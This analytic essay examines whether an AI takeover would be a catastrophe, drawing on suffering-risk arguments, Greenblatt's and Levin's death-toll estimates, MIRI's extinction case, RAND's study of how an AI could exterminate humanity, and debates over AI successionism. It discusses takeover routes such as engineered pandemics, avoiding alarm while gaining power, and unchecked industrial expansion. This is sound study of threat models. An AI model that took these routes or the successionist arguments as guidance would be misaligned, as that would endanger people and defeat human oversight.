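All of these dangers remain even if people stay in charge. Baumann (2017) divides suffering risks into *incidental* ones, where suffering is a side effect of an efficient way of doing something, and *agential* ones, where someone wants to cause harm. His main precedent for incidental risks is factory farming. Most people don't want the animals to suffer, but they want cheap meat. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

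People might treat artificial minds the same way. Daniel worries that the first sentient programs could be "voiceless", unable to communicate in language, so their makers would create huge numbers of them without noticing their distress. Economic competition could increase the suffering. Bostrom imagines a future in which most minds are copies of human brains that work constantly, and notes that anxious minds might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on a lucky match between what is profitable and what feels good.

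Deliberate cruelty could also cause suffering on this scale. If an obedient AI gave every living person a galaxy to rule as they liked, some would probably use it to torture others. A vengeful ruler could do the same in case F, where a small group holds permanent power.

There are also reasons for optimism. One writer quoted by Sotala and Gloor describes people as "not evil, just lazy", and expects them to give up cruel practices once more efficient alternatives exist, such as meat grown from cells. Shulman has argued that a civilisation might spend some of its resources on producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take the same resources to produce, even slightly benevolent people would produce more pleasure than suffering, and the deliberate pleasure could outweigh all the accidental suffering.

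An AI takeover could remove this advantage, because an AI without compassion would have no reason to create the pleasure. But it could reduce suffering compared with a human future. A single AI in control could end the competition that drives people to exploit one another. Even an indifferent AI might accidentally reduce suffering below today's level if its machines had no feelings and it had no use for farms, although it would probably do so by killing everyone. Sotala and Gloor hope for an AI that shares human values and uses its power to prevent suffering.

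### Judging case D

In case D, AIs take over and create vast numbers of suffering minds. Under the older definition, this is a suffering catastrophe if the minds' total suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. It is almost certainly also one under the later definition, unless people had good reason to expect much worse futures.

How case D compares with extinction depends on what else the world contains. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that the total suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's past. In a net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. Case D is the first kind and may also be the others, since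 it doesn't specify how many happy minds there are.

Suppose there are hardly any. If the future was worth 100 before the takeover and is worth −50 afterwards, the takeover has destroyed 150 units of value, while extinction would have destroyed 100. Case D would then be an existential catastrophe, 50% worse than extinction.

People who lived through case D might not know that anything was wrong. Baumann notes that nobody has a reliable way to detect sentience, especially in systems very different from human brains. Case D could even occur together with case C, with people living in permanent comfort while minds in nearby data centres suffered. Counting deaths would not reveal the suffering, and someone convinced that software cannot suffer would not recognise it. Case D is easy to judge a catastrophe because its minds suffer by stipulation, but in practice their suffering would be the hardest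 fact to establish.

### Putting suffering first

Nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad, other things being equal. The controversial claim is that preventing it matters more than creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor describe several ideas that support this claim:

- Helping someone matters more the worse off they are, so the most miserable minds in the universe should come first.
- It is more important to make existing people happy than to create new happy people. Nobody is harmed by never being born, but a person who exists and suffers is.
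- No amount of pleasure elsewhere can make up for torture.
- Happiness is only the absence of suffering, so creating more happy beings has no value in itself.

The last idea has roots in Buddhism and Epicurus. On this view, pleasure seems good because it makes people briefly forget their thirst, boredom and worries, and someone who is calm and has no cravings is already as well off as they can be.

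Classical utilitarians reject the asymmetry. They consider 10²⁰ happy lives as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad, and might accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for even more happiness. Greaves, whom Sotala and Gloor cite on this point, finds it remarkably hard to build an acceptable theory on the idea that creating happy people is neutral. Some versions avoid her difficulties, but they imply that creating a person is neutral if that person never suffers and bad otherwise. It would then be bad to create someone who had a wonderful life and one headache. The claim about torture has a similar problem, because it implies that a single tortured mind could outweigh a galaxy of flourishing ones.

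These objections count against the strictest versions. A person can give suffering extra weight without giving it absolute priority, and the Center on Long-Term Risk describes that weight as an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Suppose someone expects the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If they think 10 units of happiness make up for one of suffering, they should be glad humanity has a future, but if they think it takes 1,000, they should expect the future to do more harm than good.

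The Center recommends that people with such views cooperate with those who want a large and flourishing future, partly because they might be wrong about ethics. It does not conclude that they should oppose humanity's survival. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, Knutsson (2025) considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together, because measures against one may make another more likely.

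### How likely it is

The case for taking suffering risks seriously also requires that they be reasonably likely. A risk can be the worst in scale and severity and still be so improbable, or so hard to prevent, that it deserves little effort. Daniel therefore warns against arguing that suffering risks must come first just because they are the worst.

He argues that suffering risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since both depend on similar technology and neither requires evil intent. But he gives no figures, and a suffering catastrophe, unlike extinction, requires a vast number of minds that can suffer.

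Baumann and the Center also argue that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering, so that at least one may be fairly likely even if each is improbable. With ten independent routes, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or nearly 10 per cent. The trouble is that the routes are not independent, because most of them require software that can suffer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it can, and that each route then has a 10 per cent chance. Each still has an overall probability of 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one falls to 6.5 per cent. However many routes one adds, it can never exceed 10 per cent.

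No experiment has tested any of the routes from takeover to suffering. Baumann calls his own scenarios "merely informed speculation". *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019) looks instead at the conditions that would make suffering risks more likely, because reasoning about individual scenarios tends to be highly speculative. The best evidence comes from animals. Factory farming shows that indifference and efficiency can cause suffering on a huge scale, and evolution shows that a process with no aims can do so too. Both are good reasons not to assume that a powerful AI would need to be cruel to do great harm, but they provide little evidence about whether its machines would feel anything.

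Even the Center expects the future to contain more happiness than suffering, weighed equally, although it rejects some colleagues' estimate of a million to one as far too high. It adds that the average can be a poor guide to the typical outcome, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 90 per cent chance of one worth −10 give an expected value of 91, even though the future would probably be bad.

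## Would an AI takeover kill most people?

The definition of an AI takeover does not specify how many people die. If hardly anyone does, as in case C, someone who counts only deaths and damage may see no catastrophe. If about one person in 800 dies, the death toll is 10 million, which Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as a clear example of a global catastrophe. If everyone dies, as in case A, the takeover also counts as human extinction.

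Most published estimates of the chance of extinction from AI don't separate out how likely a takeover would be to kill most people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that AI researchers have publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI will kill off humanity within a decade. Leaving aside extinction without a takeover, that chance is the probability that AIs take over multiplied by the probability that they then kill everyone. People who give the same figure can therefore have very different views of what a takeover would be like. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance might think a takeover is 10 per cent likely and certain to kill everyone, or that it is 40 per cent likely and has a one in four chance of killing everyone.

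### Greenblatt's definitions

In notes from 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to estimate how many people would die if an AI takeover happened. He guesses that the expected death toll would be about half of the people now alive, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual. His definition includes changing people without their informed consent in ways that they would consider as bad as dying or that turn them into radically different people. If an AI rewired everyone's brains so that they approved of it, he would count everyone as dead. He also counts uploading (copying a brain into software) as death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead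 in this sense within 300 years.

### Three causes of death

AIs might kill people to take power or keep it. People could still threaten an AI only slightly more capable than humanity by launching missiles or building a rival AI, and an engineered pandemic would remove that threat. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes considers this by far the most plausible route to extinction. Greenblatt replies that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy. Others object that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not need one.

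The objection is fair, but coup leaders also avoid bloodshed because it provokes resistance, and that reason applies to AIs. An AI that is steadily gaining power may do best not to alarm anyone, and it gains little by killing people once it is secure. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself, including failed attempts along the way, would kill 25 per cent of people in expectation, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He assumes for both figures that industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

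AIs might also want to kill people or do something just as bad to them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Or it might harm people to carry out a threat against someone else. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely, and gives them an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

The largest danger in Greenblatt's estimate is industrial expansion. After taking over, AIs might build factories and power plants so fast that the waste heat boiled the oceans, or they might take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. He agrees that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die.

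### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt argues that AIs might well have a reason to keep people alive, because doing so would require so little of them. They could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then continue. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

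A delay matters to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move out of reach while the AI waits. But he estimates that the loss is probably well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. For comparison, a billionth of the world's annual economic output is roughly $100,000. Preserving the Earth's environment would mean giving up more resources than building shelters would, though probably still less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads might mean giving up about a trillionth.

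An AI would still need some motive to give up even this much. It might care slightly about people, or others might offer it something in return for sparing them. Those others could be aliens it meets later, or beings it never meets, through what decision theorists call acausal trade. In such a trade, each side does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same, although they never communicate.

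A small motive to save people might not be enough. An impatient AI could care a great deal about avoiding a month's delay, and several AIs competing for resources might be unable to pause without falling behind. An AI might also never get round to saving people, just as human organisations tend to neglect tiny priorities unrelated to their main business.

### How the numbers add up

Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore

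0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

or around 70 per cent. He raises this a little because the motive might be large, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, which includes a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

Adding the chances of extinction from the three causes gives 15 + 4 + 5 = 24 per cent, or roughly 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die. The expected toll is then

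0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached 35 per cent, but his other figures come close to reproducing it. If extinction is left out, they imply that industrial expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average, the takeover itself about 21 per cent, and active motives perhaps 3 per cent. Treating the causes as independent, and allowing for the fact that nobody can die twice, the share of people who die is

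1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 ≈ 0.36.

An expected toll of 51 per cent is more than 4 billion deaths, but it is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. If "a high fraction" means a majority, his figures imply at least about a one in three chance that most people die.

He later became more pessimistic. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent, and the chance of what is effectively extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. If his other figures stayed the same, the overall chance of extinction would rise to about a third and the expected toll to just over 55 per cent.

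### The argument that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think this is far too optimistic. In the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. If extinction would come through a takeover, they must also think a takeover would have a more than 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the chance of extinction is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone.

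MIRI argues that an AI could find other uses for the air, water, food and sunlight that people depend on. People could also threaten it by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Even an AI too powerful to fear them might make the Earth uninhabitable within months as its machines multiplied. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that abundant energy elsewhere in the solar system would not protect people, because an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze.

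Greenblatt accepts the central point, that indifferent AIs with all the power would kill everyone. He disagrees about how likely complete indifference is, and a great deal depends on that probability. One reader of his notes could not honestly put the chance that AIs would care even a little above 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 in Greenblatt's first calculation gives

0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12.

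The chance that a small motive protects people from industrial expansion falls from about two in three to about one in eight, though no other number has changed.

### Would a little concern be enough?

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the Earth just because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to give someone $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Offering to work for the AI might not help either. Horses could still do useful work after the invention of the car, but it was not always worth feeding them.

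This is a good answer to the claim that people are safe because space is big, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt, who assumes that the AI has at least a slight wish to keep people alive or that someone will pay it to do so.

A commenter on his notes disputed the next step, the inference that an AI that cares slightly about people would give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than filling 1 per cent of the pantry with apples. Suppose an AI can reach ten billion galaxies and would have to give up ten of them, a billionth of the total, to spare humanity. An AI that reserves a millionth of its wealth for human welfare, however rich it becomes, will give them up, but one that values humanity's survival as much as half a galaxy will not, even though it also cares slightly about people.

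Greenblatt replied that he meant concern strong enough that one would set aside a share of one's resources to act on it. He finds such concern natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics think it may be peculiar to human minds, with no particular reason to expect AI training to reproduce it. They have a point, and his original 85 per cent looks high for such a specific motive. He later put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35 per cent, so much of his optimism depends on trade with beings nobody has ever observed.

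### Caring in the right way

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to people might not give them a future they would want. It might edit people to suit its other preferences. It might grant any wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous.

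Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks this makes kindness look harder than it is. In an exchange with Soares reproduced in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, he argues that most people who wanted to help weaker creatures would change their plan if the creatures regarded it as murder, even without a complete theory of what was good for the creatures. Humans devote far more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker beings, and developers train AIs to imitate humans and to appear kind. He therefore considers it overconfident to put the chance that an AI would have even a trace of kindness near zero. He puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50 per cent.

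He does accept one reason to expect AIs to be less kind than humans. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter. If kindness hurt performance, further training could eventually remove it.

Soares became somewhat more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them to suit its preferences, instead of killing them. This concession is smaller than it seems, because Greenblatt would count many of the warped people as dead.

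The selection effect that weakens Davidson's case for AI rulers also weakens Greenblatt's argument. One of Greenblatt's commenters argued that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. Greenblatt thinks an AI could come to care slightly about people even without serious efforts at alignment. This is possible because his argument requires only a weak preference.

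### Almost everyone or almost no one

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt's notes, estimates that about 89 per cent of people would die in expectation if AIs took over. He thinks a toll near half of humanity is unlikely because people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

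He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number of people in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. His figure of 89 per cent follows if the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average and takeovers occur only in the two deadlier groups:

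(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89.

On this reading, a bloodless takeover like case C would not count as a takeover. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the expected death toll would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70 per cent. Levin's argument against middling death tolls is persuasive for an open war between people and AIs, but less so for an AI strong enough to prevent resistance without killing anyone.

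The table compares these estimates, which are all conditional on an AI takeover. The second row and Levin's chance of extinction are calculated from the figures above.

| Estimate | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, original | about 25% | about 50% |
| Greenblatt, with his later figures | about 33% | a little over 55% |
| Levin | about 78%, including a few survivors in captivity | about 89% |
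| MIRI, if extinction comes through takeover | above 90% | above 90% |

### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could exterminate humanity, leaving aside whether it would want to. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tested this by looking for one involving nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

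They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all the world's warheads, of which there are more than 12,000. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, though ordinary global warming would not.

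Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without people. They judged extinction very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

The study is most relevant to an AI that has not yet taken over. An AI with effectively all the power would already control the physical systems and would have much less need to hide. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, adds that such an AI could take as long as it liked to find the last survivors. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, whereas in the industrial expansion that worries Greenblatt and MIRI, people would die as a side effect. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that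 the takeover itself would kill everyone, but little reassurance about what would happen afterward.

### What could change the estimates

These percentages, including Greenblatt's 85 per cent, are structured judgements rather than measured frequencies, because nobody has observed an AI takeover. Breaking the estimate into parts is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter. The estimates differ most on whether AIs would have any motive to spare people, and whether that motive would still matter when weighed against whole galaxies. Assumptions about the AIs' strength also matter, since weaker AIs, or several competing ones, would have more reason to kill people.

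Some of these questions can be investigated. Researchers could test whether AIs protect weaker parties when doing so means giving up a reward, and whether they still do when that reward is enormous. The evidence would be stronger if the behaviour persisted after further training and when the AI believed nobody was watching. Engineers could estimate how fast automated industry might grow, how much heat it would release and how long it would take to shelter 8 billion people. Better defences against pandemics would make a deadly takeover harder. There is almost no evidence about whether distant aliens would compensate AIs for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll should barely change what anyone does.

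### Judging case A

In case A everyone dies, which is human extinction and also meets every death-based threshold for a global catastrophe. Even Greenblatt's original estimate puts the chance of this at about one in four if AIs take over.

Whether a future matches case A may depend on the definition of death. If AIs rewired everyone's brain, Greenblatt would call the result extinction, but Sienicki and Sienicki would not, because members of *Homo sapiens* would still be alive.

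A few survivors would also make less difference than in Parfit's comparison of nuclear wars, because under permanent AI rule they could rebuild civilisation only if the AIs let them. A takeover that left 8,000 people in an enclosure would not be extinction, but it would be much closer to case A than a plague that left the same number free would be.

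## Would a future run by AIs be worth much less?

AIs that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, unlike an asteroid that did the same. Matthew Barnett draws this contrast in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where "unaligned" means that the AIs don't share human preferences. If existential catastrophe is defined in terms of lost value, whether a takeover counts as one depends on how the value of the AIs' civilisation would compare with that of the one people would have built.

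Suppose a future led by people is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, and call the expected value of the future after a takeover *v*. If people thought a takeover very unlikely, the expected value beforehand was close to 1, so the takeover destroys about 1 − *v*. Greaves's formula counts it as an existential catastrophe if the loss exceeds α, the fraction of value that has to disappear. The condition is therefore

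*v* < 1 − α.

If α is one half, the AIs' future must be worth less than 0.5, and if α is nine tenths, it must be worth less than 0.1. These limits fall only slightly, to about 0.47 and 0.09, if people gave the takeover a 10 per cent chance beforehand.

The value *v* is an average over all the AIs that might take over. If one in five would build a future as good as a human-led one and the rest would build a worthless one, *v* is 0.2. A takeover would then be an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5 but not if α is 0.9.

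### Carlsmith's final premise

Carlsmith's final premise is that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He gives this a 95 per cent chance of being true if his other premises are, but says he hasn't thought about it very much.

Carlsmith defends the premise mainly by questioning the reasons for optimism. He doesn't believe that all very intelligent minds would come to want the same things, whether because those things are objectively right or for some other reason. He argues that an AI built to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, because it became more intelligent, even after it learned what people mean by "good". He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents would converge on cooperation because it benefits them, but thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AIs are much more powerful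 than people and may have little to gain from being nice.

He also mentions, without pursuing the point, that the AIs might be conscious by default, feel pleasure, get what they want, or partly share human values. Most of the case for AI successors depends on possibilities like these, and the 95 per cent figure implies that they are unlikely.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their median for the final premise was 40 per cent. Using this figure instead of his own 95 per cent lowers his original estimate of the risk by 2070 from about 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, without changing the chance of disempowerment.

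Carlsmith is reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on this premise because he regards it as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. That is fair for the ethics, since skill at predicting events is little evidence of skill at judging how much they matter. But the premise also depends on a forecast of what the AIs would do with the world, and the superforecasters' doubts deserve some weight there.

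### The case for AI successors

Some people would welcome AIs as humanity's heirs. Chin and colleagues report that "AI successionism" has gradually gained momentum in recent years, but the idea is older. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, written early this century, criticised people who predicted that intelligent machines would replace humanity and wholeheartedly advocated it. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) calls the appeal of such views the "lure of surrender". If AIs are better and smarter than we are, resisting them can look selfish and parochial.

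Someone can defend AI successors and still think *Homo sapiens* is important. Greaves suggests that intelligence and sentience are what make humans special from an impartial point of view, and that a species that replaced us might have both. She adds that even if non-sentient AIs took over and humans went extinct, this need not be an existential catastrophe, because the AIs might go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Her remark shows only that this is possible, since it doesn't explain why the AIs would create such beings.

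Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives a moral argument for replacing humanity with artificial beings. Many people agree that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves by making future generations much worse off, even if our choice also changes who is born. Shiller thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept that we should make future generations much better off when we would lose little by doing so. He argues that human lives are far from ideal. We age, fall ill, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly, partly because evolution favoured survival over well-being. If engineers could build artificial beings who fall in love and write novels but lack these defects, the same land and energy could support better lives. He concludes that we should then let humanity die out, perhaps over several generations, and leave the world to these beings.

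If Shiller is right, a future without humans could be worth more than 1. But he assumes engineers can give artificial minds whatever character they choose, including kindness and wisdom. The developers of misaligned AIs would have failed to do this, so his argument gives little reason to expect such AIs to be good successors.

Barnett focuses more directly on AIs that developers failed to align. He finds no clear reason for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, to expect their future to be worse than ours. A civilisation of AIs obsessed with paperclips could still be full of satisfaction if making paperclips felt good to them. A person's desire for a luxury watch seems no nobler, yet satisfying it can make the person happy. Barnett also expects AIs to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable, because they learn largely from human data.

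He also doubts that people would use the universe to create as much well-being as possible. Most people want comfort for themselves and their families. Few are total utilitarians, and many would rather leave wild places alone than build data centres there for conscious AIs. This point is useful because *v* compares the AIs' future with the one people would actually create, not an ideal one. If people would waste most of their opportunities, AIs could match them without doing very well.

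Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), thinks AIs, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humans. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should run, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

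Even if all four steps are correct, they show only who will hold power, and Sutton agrees that the outcome could be good or bad. He welcomes it for other reasons. He sees the arrival of minds that can design other minds as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends courage, pride and a sense of adventure. According to *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat's report on a 2023 conference, Sutton has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves and that some might be more like citizens than tools.

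The comparison with offspring did not reassure Patel. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Similarly, a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer.

### Christiano's middle position

Christiano thinks the comparison with children makes people too optimistic. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising some strange equivalent of profit. He also warns that people may confuse whether an AI's welfare matters with whether the AI wants good things, even though a conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run the galaxy.

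But he rejects the opposite view, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If the aligned AI's future is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth at least about 0.9. This test is much stricter than avoiding existential catastrophe. An AI whose future was worth 0.6 would fail it, but its takeover would not be an existential catastrophe even with α at one half.

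Christiano describes a deliberately implausible way to build an unaligned AI, to show that some unaligned AIs could pass. Developers simulate the Earth and wait for evolution to produce an intelligent civilisation. Shortly before its technology catches up with ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect be swapping worlds, which seems better for all of them than a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a world without giving one up. The developers would therefore test the simulated civilisation first and hand over control only if its members would do the same for others.

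The thought experiment makes it plausible that a mind could deserve trust without sharing our exact preferences. It gives less reason for optimism about takeovers, because an AI that seizes power from unwilling people is behaving like the selfish civilisations the test is meant to exclude.

Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs would recover about 25 per cent of the expected value that people lose by building them. If the AIs' future would otherwise be worthless, his guess makes *v* about 0.25, so a takeover would be an existential catastrophe with α at one half but not with α at nine tenths. He added that further thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent, a range that allows either answer at both values of α.

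### Fragile values and unfeeling minds

A common reply to the case for successors is that value is fragile, as Yudkowsky and others have argued. A good future needs many things, such as happiness, variety, friendship and someone to experience them. AIs that cared about all but one of these could create a nearly worthless future. For example, AIs that valued happiness but not variety might fill every galaxy with copies of the same pleasant experience.

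How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a good future has five equally important ingredients, and the AIs achieve 80 per cent of each. If the ingredients simply add up, the future is worth 0.8. If each one matters only in combination with the others, it may be more accurate to multiply them, which gives

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

With α at one half, the takeover is an existential catastrophe in the second calculation but not in the first. If the AIs fully achieve four of the five ingredients and leave out the fifth, the sum is still 0.8, but the product is zero. Real values probably combine adding and multiplying, since a future without music would lose some of its value, while one without any conscious minds might lose all of it.

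Barnett's point about human data makes it less likely that AIs would leave out something important through ignorance. But as Carlsmith's chess example shows, an AI could know what people value without wanting it. Christiano also doubts that AIs would create much value by accident. If they made objects for some other reason, and those objects happened to have pleasant experiences, the total value would probably be small because nobody would be trying to increase it. The same doubt applies to Greaves's non-sentient AIs, which would need some motive to give other beings good lives.

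Another worry is that the AIs might have no experiences. Barnett considers this unlikely for sophisticated AIs. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too. The octopus comparison is reasonable evidence that consciousness doesn't require a human brain, but it is weaker evidence about software, because octopuses and humans both have living nerve cells.

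Uncertainty about whether the AIs would be sentient is large enough to change the result. Suppose sentient AIs would build a future worth 0.7 and non-sentient ones would build a future worth 0. Someone who gives sentience a 60 per cent chance gets an expected value of 0.42, below the limit of 0.5, while someone who gives it an 80 per cent chance gets 0.56, above the limit.

### Taking power without consent

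Even if a future run by AIs were excellent, people could object to how the AIs gained control. Defenders of succession largely agree. Shiller says his argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. An AI takeover is by definition against people's wishes, so neither of them is defending one.

Carlsmith thinks sophisticated AIs may eventually have just claims to political rights, and he doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over them. He thinks sharing power with AIs may turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing. He says we currently have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve what kind of moral concern.

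There is a practical reason to insist on choosing, even for someone who attaches no importance to consent in itself. Suppose a future run by AIs is equally likely to be worth 1.2 or 0, and a future run by people is worth 1. If the AIs take over now, the expected value is 0.6. If people first find out which kind of AI they have, and hand over power only to the good kind, it is

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1.

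The takeover loses about 45 per cent of that value because it removes the chance to investigate. Christiano similarly argues for building aligned AI even when an unaligned AI would probably be a good successor, because aligned AI gives people time to think before they do anything irreversible. The argument assumes that people would use the time well, which they might not.

Others think consent matters whatever the consequences. If a thief steals a painting from a private house and gives it to a museum, millions of people may enjoy it, but the theft was still wrong. But a wrongful act can have a good result, so a takeover could be wrong without destroying most of the future's value. To argue from the lack of consent that it did destroy most of that value, one has to count consent or self-government as part of what makes a future valuable.

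### Facts and values

People who disagree about whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe may disagree about facts, such as whether the AIs will be sentient, what they will want, and what people would otherwise do with the future. Or they may agree on the facts and disagree about whether human survival and consent matter in themselves.

Barnett thinks the survival of the species matters much less than the lives and preferences of individuals. He calls the opposite view "human species preservationism" and objects that it discriminates by species. But a person can favour humanity and still think that other minds count. In the Confucian ideal of graded love, people owe more to their families than to neighbours, and more to neighbours than to strangers. Someone might extend this to species and care most about the future of their own, while accepting that a neutral observer would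 value another species' future just as much.

The table shows how the two kinds of disagreement interact. It compares two people who both set α at one half. One counts only well-being, no matter whose it is. The other thinks human survival and self-government make up 60 per cent of the value of a good future, and well-being the remaining 40. Humanity has died out in every case.

| | The AIs flourish | The AIs feel nothing |
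|---|---|---|
| Counts only well-being | worth 1, not an existential catastrophe | worth 0, an existential catastrophe |
| Also values human survival and self-government | worth 0.4, an existential catastrophe | worth 0, an existential catastrophe |

Evidence that the AIs were sentient could change the answer of the person who counts only well-being, but not the other person's. If α were 0.9, it could change both answers.

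### Judging case E

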